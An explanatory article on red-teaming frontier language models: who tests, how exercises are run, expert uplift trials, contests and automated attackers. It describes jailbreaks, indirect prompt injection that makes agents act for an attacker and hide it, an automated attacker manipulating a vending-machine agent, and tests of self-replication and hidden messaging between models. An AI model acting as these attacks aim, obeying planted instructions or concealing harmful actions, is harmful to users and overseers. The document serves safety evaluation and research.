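# Red-teaming frontier language models: who tests, how they are directed, and what their findings show

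## What red-teaming a language model involves

Red-teaming a language model means probing it, usually before release, to find harmful things that it can do or that people can make it do. Some members of the red team work for the company that built the model. Others come from outside, and may include virologists, network-security specialists or people skilled at getting chatbots to misbehave. The team questions the model, gives it tasks and reports what goes wrong to the developer, which can then retrain the model, add filters, limit who may use it or withhold it.

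Official definitions are similarly loose. The 2023 US executive order on AI called red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who looks for them, with what resources, and what happens afterwards. They compared six well-known exercises and found that the organisers differed on each of these points. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it also used the term for stress testing and boundary testing (looking for odd cases where the model fails), partly because its testers had got used to the word.

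### Capability and safeguards

Red-teamers try to answer two separate questions: what the model is able to do, and whether its safeguards hold.

To find out what a model can do, testers need a version that will answer them. Developers therefore provide a helpful-only model, which has had the usual training in following instructions but no training in refusing dangerous requests. If the ordinary version refuses a virologist's question, the virologist can't tell whether it could have answered. The raw model, which has had neither kind of training, is a poor substitute. OpenAI found that its outside experts struggled to use the raw GPT-4 effectively, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that models at that stage generally do not show the full extent of what they can do.

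Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent misuse: refusal training, classifiers (smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block suspicious ones), rules about who gets access, and monitoring. Testers attack these safeguards on the version the public will get, or on the closest version available at the time.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported on both ability and refusal for one risk, political influence operations, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's testing at release.) The helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation by itself, and the fully trained version kept refusing to try. Both results are needed to judge the risk, because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and anyone who gets past the refusal could then use it.

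Either kind of test should start from a threat model, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" A model's answer that would greatly help a teenager cause harm may add nothing to what a state laboratory can already do.

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Task-specific jailbreaks work for one or a few prohibited tasks, while universal jailbreaks work for most or all of the prohibited tasks in a field. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks universal jailbreaks as the most worrying and narrow ones as typically of low to moderate severity. It also describes a minor kind that only unlocks requests the classifiers were blocking out of caution, which are very unlikely to be harmful. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because serious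 attacks tend to have many steps, and, as Anthropic noted elsewhere, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the harmful output sought. Developers often report the share of requests the model refused instead. On a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every response other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. Counting this way may overstate the attacker's success, since an answer can be useless without being a refusal. The results also apply only to the attacks in the set.

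### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, went through all the usual stages. The threat model centred on a novice causing biological harm. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities classifies a model as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

To test capability, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They scored it about 7.7 out of 10 on average across the tasks they attempted. They judged its knowledge close to a specialist's but found it worse at multi-step work with software tools. They thought it could considerably speed up graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that undergraduates would still lack laboratory skills and that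 the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but rated it High anyway, reasoning that a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any one of them appearing to. The rating triggered the company's stronger safeguards.

A red team from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had been attacking those safeguards since May. It combined experts in attacking AI systems with experts in biosecurity. The main source for what followed is OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so its praise deserves some skepticism.

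UK AISI's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off chosen defences, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could examine one part at a time. Instructions to red teams vary widely, and their wording may change what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) identifies thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differ across 228 exercises.

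The team attacked by hand and with automated tools. It wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the weaknesses it found, and OpenAI staff judged how serious each problem was and who should deal with it. In its own campaigns, OpenAI asks testers for reports in a standard format containing the prompt and the model's answer, a category, a risk rating, and an explanation of the rating.

OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product's engineering, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by training its classifiers further. Several of the weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. UK AISI then attacked the repaired version. The two teams met roughly once a week, OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings, and it measured its improved monitors against the universal jailbreaks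 UK AISI had already discovered.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5, which the same work covered, in August. The safeguards could still be broken. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered them substantially stronger by the end of the work, when a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags during its development. OpenAI inferred that a real attacker would probably be flagged and eventually banned. That is plausible, but the testers worked with the ban system switched off, so their attacks did not test it. OpenAI's post described the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single release, and did not explain who weighed the remaining weaknesses against the launches.

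### Who does the testing

Government institutes like UK AISI are one of several kinds of tester. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested ChatGPT agent, looking for ordinary security holes. It found two and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

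In-house staff usually test first, since they can start early and the company doesn't have to share confidential information with outsiders. When Microsoft gained access to GPT-4 in October 2022, it assembled more than 20 employees from law, policy, engineering, security and other departments to explore the model, and later more than 50 to test the Bing chatbot built on it. Contracted experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks, like the seven biologists above. Crowd workers are members of the public whom a developer pays to try to make the model misbehave, often through online platforms. Bounty contestants get paid only if they succeed. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with relevant experience to find one universal jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten biology and chemistry questions in a set. Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work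 inside the company with access similar to its staff's.

Software now does much of the attacking as well. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. People still choose the target and write the instructions for these searches.

### Where the practice came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union, and the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending teams to play the attacker against classified computer systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Army set up a school at Fort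 Leavenworth that taught officers to argue against their own side's plans.

Majumdar and colleagues think the AI industry has kept the least interesting part of military red-teaming. A military red team could question a plan before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly give testers a finished model and ask them to break it. Their criticism is fair, since none of the stages described above lets a tester ask whether the product should exist. Still, a developer that wants to know whether a particular model will help a poisoner has to test that model.

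Language models became a regular target of red-teaming in 2022. Google DeepMind used one model to attack its Gopher chatbot with about 500,000 generated questions, a small share of which drew offensive replies. Anthropic began its red-teaming research with crowd workers in the middle of that year, before it had released any product. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) reports that there were few standards to follow at the time. OpenAI used outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 early in the year and began recruiting them for GPT-4 in August.

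Much later red-teaming followed the pattern of the GPT-4 exercise. OpenAI says more than 50 experts took part, but *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the number as 41. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They worked in repeated rounds, first on early versions of the model and then on versions with safeguards under development, and OpenAI revised its guesses about where the dangers lay along the way. Separately, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

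OpenAI used the red team's prompts in training GPT-4 to refuse requests for prohibited content. Together with its other measures, this cut the model's tendency to answer such requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, though jailbreaks still worked. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts it picked had advanced degrees or industry experience, as well as ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

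Other developers took up the practice quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading labs publicly committed to investing more in red-teaming. That summer thousands of people attacked models from several companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, and the executive order followed in the autumn. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were routinely reporting red-team results when they released a major model.

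### Why developers bring in outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, list four purposes for external red-teaming. One is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted. Another is to stress-test safeguards, as when red-teamers found a class of wording that got past DALL·E's filters against sexual images, which OpenAI then strengthened before release. A third is to bring in outside expertise, such as that of the scientists who judged how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. The last is independent assessment, which is supposed to make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

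That last purpose is the hardest to fulfil under the arrangements the paper describes. OpenAI's staff generally decide first which areas to test, though the outside testers can widen the scope once they join. OpenAI also chooses the testers, sets their access, writes their instructions and decides how its existing policies apply to the results. The GPT-4 report thanks its testers by name and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's release plans, a sensible precaution because readers could easily mistake such a list for an endorsement.

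### Red teams and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is easy to repeat, and because every model gets the same questions, a developer can compare this year's model with last year's. But it measures only what its designers thought to include. A red-teamer, by contrast, can follow up a strange answer, change approach or abandon an attack that isn't working. The drawback is that two teams may report different findings about the same model, and nobody can be sure whether the difference comes from the model or the teams.

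ChatGPT agent offers a small example of what a benchmark can miss. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then spent about ten hours with the product. They judged that it let them combine background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request more effectively than earlier models did, and that it cited obscure publications more accurately. This is thin evidence, but it concerns abilities that would matter to a would-be attacker.

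Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers especially where no reliable benchmark exists yet, or where nobody knows a new system well enough to say what a good one would measure. The testers' findings can then become a benchmark. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in simple codes, and OpenAI later built evaluations of whether one model could hide a message for another to read. Anthropic describes a similar process in which experts probe freely, settle on the prompts that work best, and then have a language model generate hundreds or thousands of variations of them.

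Old attacks are also useful as benchmarks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that it withstood the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, because known jailbreaks can't show whether a model is vulnerable to new ones.

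## Who should be on the team

A red team that tests for misuse has to get a harmful answer out of the model and judge whether that answer would help anyone do harm. Few people are good at both. A toxicologist may give up when the model refuses, while someone skilled at getting past refusals may be unable to tell a working procedure from nonsense. The team also needs someone who can notice harms the developer never thought of, and that may have to be a third person.

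### What each kind of tester contributes

A red team needs domain experts, who know the field in which the harm could occur, mainly to judge the model's answers. Judging them is difficult because a language model's mistakes look much like its correct statements. In 2026, chemists testing Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it presented quantities with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. The chemists had to work the quantities out again to tell which were sound. A tester with no chemistry could not have done this, and might have misjudged whether an answer was dangerous or useless. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models get better at reasoning about specialist subjects.

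An expert working alone may underestimate the model. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes knowledge of the science, knowledge of language models and, often, several rounds of revision. Performance drops quickly when users steer the model badly. Using a helpful-only model removes the refusals but doesn't solve this problem. If a virologist stops after one mediocre answer, her prompting may be more to blame than the model.

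Attack specialists are skilled at getting language models to do what developers have trained them to refuse. They can adjust each message to the model's last reply. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers commissioned expert red-teamers to attack four defences through a chat window. Earlier tests of such defences had mostly used single-message attacks. The human red-teamers' success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

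These specialists often can't assess the content of a model's answers. Someone who gets a model to produce a page of forbidden chemistry has shown that a safeguard failed, but usually can't say whether the chemistry would work. If it wouldn't, the developer still needs to fix the safeguard, but the problem is less urgent than it first appeared.

People from other regions and language communities notice failures that the developer's staff would miss. A coded insult or a false rumour about a local election may look harmless to an engineer in California. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing covers only English, and that most employees who red-team have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Ahmad and colleagues suggest choosing testers partly by region and language, as well as by age, gender, education and profession, and changing the mix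 with the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it paid more attention to misinformation and bias. GPT-4o's speech testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used the data to check how well the model performed, and what it refused, for different speakers.

One person can't represent a whole region. A tester who finds a failure in Swahili may also not be able to tell whether it comes from the model's training or from a filter that works only in English, but the developer's own staff can look that up.

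Insiders know how the company built the system, what earlier tests found and which defences run where, so they can target weak spots that an outsider would find only by luck. But they often share the assumptions that went into the system. For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues recommend drawing the team from several professions. They think technical staff can best find flaws in the model, policy specialists can best find conflicts with regulation, ethicists can best find conflicts of values, and domain specialists can best assess real-world effects. A team of only engineers will probably find mostly engineering faults.

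### The expert exercises on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic combined several of these kinds of people when it tested Claude Mythos 5 for chemical and biological dangers, as described in its June 2026 system card. Mythos 5 is the model underlying Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use with extra safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for this kind of danger. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic had decided to treat Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold, so the exercises with people mattered most for judging whether it had crossed the higher one.

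Panels of experts, some from inside the company and some from the consultancy Deloitte, worked through the stages of weapon development with a helpful-only version of the model. They said the model could make expert research faster and broader. Two biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and the chemists rated its help at or near specialist level. The panels also found that it made arithmetic errors, invented citations and gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. It chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and its first plans were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise or retract them. The Deloitte panel noticed that it often detected a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

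Only an expert would notice most of these faults. They matter to the risk assessment because a novice would miss them, and the novice's project might fail as a result. One weakness of the method, however, was that the experts who guided the model in writing catastrophic scenarios also graded those scenarios, and found them largely feasible.

Anthropic ran a different exercise with a group called Frontier Design to test whether the model could replace specialist knowledge, using a defensive task as a substitute for a dangerous one. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours over two days. Each pair had to design a complete strategy for protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered version of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance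 to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the results.

Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic called this the strongest single piece of evidence that the model was near the higher threshold, and said it suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

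If background made no difference and chance decided the ranking of the six pairs, the three generalist pairs could occupy three of the six places in 20 ways, and in four of these they would take both of the top two places. A result like Anthropic's would therefore turn up one time in five. That is far too often to conclude that generalists with the model do better than specialists with it, though Anthropic needed only the gap between them to have closed.

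The result is decent evidence that the specialists had no overwhelming advantage, but weak evidence that they had none. Suppose the ranking were a lottery in which each specialist pair held two tickets and each generalist pair held one. The chance that generalists would take the top two places is 3/9 × 2/8, or about 8%, which is not far below the 20% chance if neither group had an advantage. The exercise therefore barely distinguishes a modest advantage from none. If each specialist pair held five tickets, the chance would fall to about 2%.

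All six pairs had the model, so nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model. Each pair also included both a biologist and a language-model expert, and six pairs are too few to separate the effects of their skills.

Anthropic also ran what it called uplift trials, a term that usually refers to experiments comparing people who have the model with people who don't on the same task. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. All ten worked independently, and outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reported that the model gave significant uplift over the internet-only group, and that the participants thought it had made up for expertise they lacked. Most of the uplift was moderate, because the plans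 still relied on untested physics and on scaling up in ways the model couldn't work out.

Ten people can be enough to show a large effect. If the three chemists without the model had taken the bottom three places, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 120. But the system card gives no individual scores, so readers can't tell whether that happened. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist would also shift its average a lot.

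The biology trial used five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but when Anthropic had their plans stress-tested, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic described no comparison teams working without the model, so the uplift is the participants' own impression. All five teams also settled on the same broad class of agent. They may have done so because it was the obvious choice, or because they were all consulting the same model, in which case their results are not fully independent evidence.

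Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It cited the weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement that the experts had reported, and acknowledged that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the designs would work. It still restricted advanced biology in the public version. Acting on thin evidence of danger makes sense because a false alarm denies some researchers access, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Findings from the same few teams would have been poor grounds for declaring the model safe.

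### From crowd workers to contests

Four years earlier, Anthropic had relied on a much larger group of people with no particular expertise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 crowd workers in the United States, most of whom came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something obnoxious, offensive or harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes, each with four kinds of safety treatment.

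About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were consistently better than others at getting harmful replies. Others used a fill-in-the-blank sentence to produce many nearly identical attacks, because they earned more money by finishing more conversations. When Ganguli and colleagues corrected for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, their main findings held up. One was that larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers. Uneven skill therefore seems to do little harm when comparing models. It matters more when looking for new kinds of failure, because testers learn little from nearly identical attacks.

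Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agreed on what counted as success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale as the workers. Agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, was 0.32 for the five-point scale with the original worker included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55, the highest figure they obtained, when they also left out the original worker.

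The crowdworkers also missed things. Those who asked for bomb instructions may not have been able to tell whether the replies were accurate. None tried to get the models to write harmful software, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of role-playing attacks that was absent from the crowdworkers' data. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking organisations with specialist knowledge to test the model too, and Anthropic now does something similar with its expert panels.

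Open contests took over the crowd's other role of bringing in many people with varied ideas. In *HackAPrompt*, an early contest, about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). In each challenge, entrants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. A computer could check whether they had succeeded, so raters had nothing to disagree about, but the tasks were very different from real harm.

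*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest run by Gray Swan, which organises AI security contests, with support from government institutes and leading developers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of the user. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed this.

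The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in 2022, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues warn that contestants chose which scenarios and disguised models to attack, so effort was uneven across them.

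CAISI, the US government's testing centre, helped analyse a red-teaming competition and explained its interest in the contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Models increasingly resist the attacks in fixed tests, and a contest shows what new attacks determined people can devise. CAISI also reported that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. This suggests that a developer with only a few good attackers should set them on its most resistant model.

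Such contests have become regular events. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty with large prizes that Reflection and other developers were sponsoring. Contests do not replace domain experts, though. A contestant who knows no biology can prove that an agent sent off a private file, but could not judge a plan for growing a virus.

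### Human and automated attackers

Automated attackers now compete with human contestants. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that early ones often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Two later comparisons with people give opposite impressions of how much this has changed, partly because they use different ways of counting human success.

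The earlier comparison favoured people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers tailored attacks to each defence, and against most of the defences these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also held a contest with over 500 participants and compared the contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios. In the search, a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, read the target's responses and built on the most promising attempts.

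Together, the contestants broke all 29 scenarios. The search broke 69%, using up to 800 queries for each. But the figure for people counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search got a single run. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search's results varied a lot between runs and that several runs would probably have done much better. They also compared the search with the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Hiring one good attacker therefore doesn't give a developer the same coverage as a contest, which broke every scenario because it had many different people, each of whom might think of something the others hadn't.

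By July 2026 OpenAI had trained a much stronger automated attacker called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. In each round, the training system selected a task that an AI agent might do, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a harmful goal. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on a target model, and revised it based on the response before submitting a final version. Automated checks rejected any attack that changed things a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack succeeded, and the target earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both learned from the result, so each faced a tougher opponent as training went on.

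The researchers found that an attacker trained against one target often came to rely on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many targets with different weaknesses pushed it to find each one's vulnerabilities, which partly solves the repetition problem that OpenAI described in 2024. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

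OpenAI then gave GPT-Red scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates, which include weak attempts along with strong ones. The 13% therefore measures something different from the 100% that Nasr and colleagues got by pooling everyone's efforts. If OpenAI had counted a scenario as broken whenever any contestant broke it, the human figure would probably have been higher.

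The rules of the contest also suited GPT-Red, because attackers had one chance to plant text and couldn't hold a conversation with the agent. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reported that the system is not very good at attacks that use images or at back-and-forth attacks, which human attackers handle easily. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on both, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its success at prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of how well it would extract dangerous biological information.

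On a well-defined problem, though, GPT-Red does seem better than most people. One of its creators told MIT Technology Review that it is extremely persistent in refining an attack until it finds the most effective version. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, it kept making progress on the hard ones after an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools had stalled. It also found weaknesses in a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it at a low price, and cancel another customer's order.

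GPT-Red also discovered a kind of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, which exploits the way models treat their own written reasoning. But a team of outside researchers, without GPT-Red's enormous training budget, came up with a very similar attack at about the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first.

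People still seem better at finding problems that nobody has defined yet. Humans wrote the contest scenarios and chose the harmful goals before GPT-Red attempted any of them. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. They also had to define success in advance. For forbidden content, they used a written scoring guide that gave GPT-Red more reward the closer an answer came to the most harmful one imaginable. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders can be fooled. An attacker that learns from such a grader may get better at producing text that only looks dangerous, and a domain expert would have to read the answers to tell whether they are.

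OpenAI combines human and automated attackers by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asking for all the variations. OpenAI argues that human exercises take too long to organise and produce too few examples to train a model on. Software clearly solves that problem. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that it would be useful to work out where human testing is most needed. The evidence so far suggests that human testers are most needed for long conversations, images, judging specialist answers and deciding what to test.

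### Insiders, outsiders and the harms a developer expects

A developer also has to decide how many of these people should come from outside. Insiders can start earlier, have access to company secrets, and already know the system. OpenAI's staff can now also attack models with GPT-Red, which outside testers don't have because the company does not plan to release it. Outsiders bring risks. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a new jailbreak could help malicious users if it leaks, and that testers with research or business interests see a product before their rivals do.

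Outsiders bring independence and fresh assumptions to a red team. Independence matters most when the results could delay a launch. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 in-house, but outside testers also examined the model, and their findings informed the company's decisions about risk and release. Having outside experts grade the crop exercise was a sensible safeguard, because a company should not grade its own work on a question this important, but Anthropic still chose the task and the threshold.

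Testers from outside the company don't always bring fresh assumptions. The 324 crowd workers of 2022 were all outsiders, yet a few Anthropic employees found a class of attack that none of the workers had recorded. But in the case of GPT-Red's new attack, outsiders kept pace with a well-funded internal project. Outsiders help most when they know something the staff don't, or have tried something the staff haven't.

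Critics' deeper objection is that the developer chooses the outsiders. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Ji works, drew on a December 2024 workshop of academics, officials and company staff to argue that a red-teaming exercise starts from the developer's predictions about what harm its model might do. Those predictions influence who joins the team, which scenarios it tests and what the company does afterwards. A harm the company didn't predict may therefore go untested. CSET adds that the testers' expertise may not match the goals of the exercise, and that the testers may not resemble the people who will use or abuse the product.

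The exercises on Mythos 5 fit this description. Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and recruited chemists, biologists and people with operational experience to test the model against them. These testers could say a good deal about weapons but had no reason to comment on other problems, such as bad medical advice in Hindi. That focus was reasonable, since nobody can test for catastrophe without deciding which one to look for, but it would be a mistake for the company to choose every team this way.

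Open-ended testing is a partial answer. According to Ahmad and colleagues, when OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore the model as they choose. CSET also suggests releasing a model to a small group of users first, as software companies do with trial versions, and letting members of the public join red-teaming exercises. Both would bring in people the developer didn't choose to investigate a particular concern.

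Contests seem to offer only part of the same benefit. Anyone could enter the Gray Swan contest, but contestants could attack only the 41 scenarios that the organisers had designed with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Open entry brings in new attackers, but it brings in new questions only if the organisers also let people propose their own.

Almost no team includes highly skilled malicious actors. CSET notes that testers may fail to represent both these attackers and ordinary users. A developer can hire a virologist, a Swahili speaker or a contest winner, but not the hostile group it fears most. A consultant working for a few hours is a poor substitute for people who could spend months on the same attack.

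## Time, pay and persistence

Testers need time because wording that works on one model may fail on another, and they learn what works mostly through failed attempts. Attempts that partly work show them where to push, and with enough time they can combine several. CAISI's staff did this with the two security holes in ChatGPT agent, which they might have reported as useless if they had stopped after an hour.

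Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even when the tester learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The chance should rise faster if testers learn as they go, and will rise more slowly if they keep retrying one idea. Developers now report some results by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within one, ten and a hundred tries, using attacks collected in a Gray Swan contest.

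### How much time is enough

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) estimated that domain experts and language-model experts would together need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it could do in one field. Anthropic's trial project in biology took more than 150 hours over six months. The biosecurity experts had to learn how to talk to the model and get past its refusals as well as judge its answers. The model seldom produced expert-level knowledge in most areas they studied but did so more often in some, so a short test could easily have covered only the areas where it was weak.

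Few later exercises with experts have been that long. The seven biologists who tested ChatGPT agent spent between 21 and 35 hours on it in total. The six pairs in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise spent 96 hours with the model, or 192 counting both members of each pair. The 2023 figure is only a rough guide, since Anthropic didn't explain how it was calculated, and it may take less prompting to draw out newer models' knowledge.

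Breaking safeguards can take much less time. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI also wrote that its launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified, but this doesn't show whether UK AISI's attack still worked.

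The six-hour figure also doesn't reflect what the testers already knew. UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025, so it probably started with a good idea of where to look, while a newcomer might have spent six hours learning what triggers a block.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is also rising. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that for some models tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it went from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This 42-fold increase is close to the 40-fold difference in expert effort that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for two models released six months apart. Davies also reported that biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI still broke every system it tested. Because jailbreaks are taking longer to find, a developer that spends the same number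 of hours testing each new model is running a weaker test each time.

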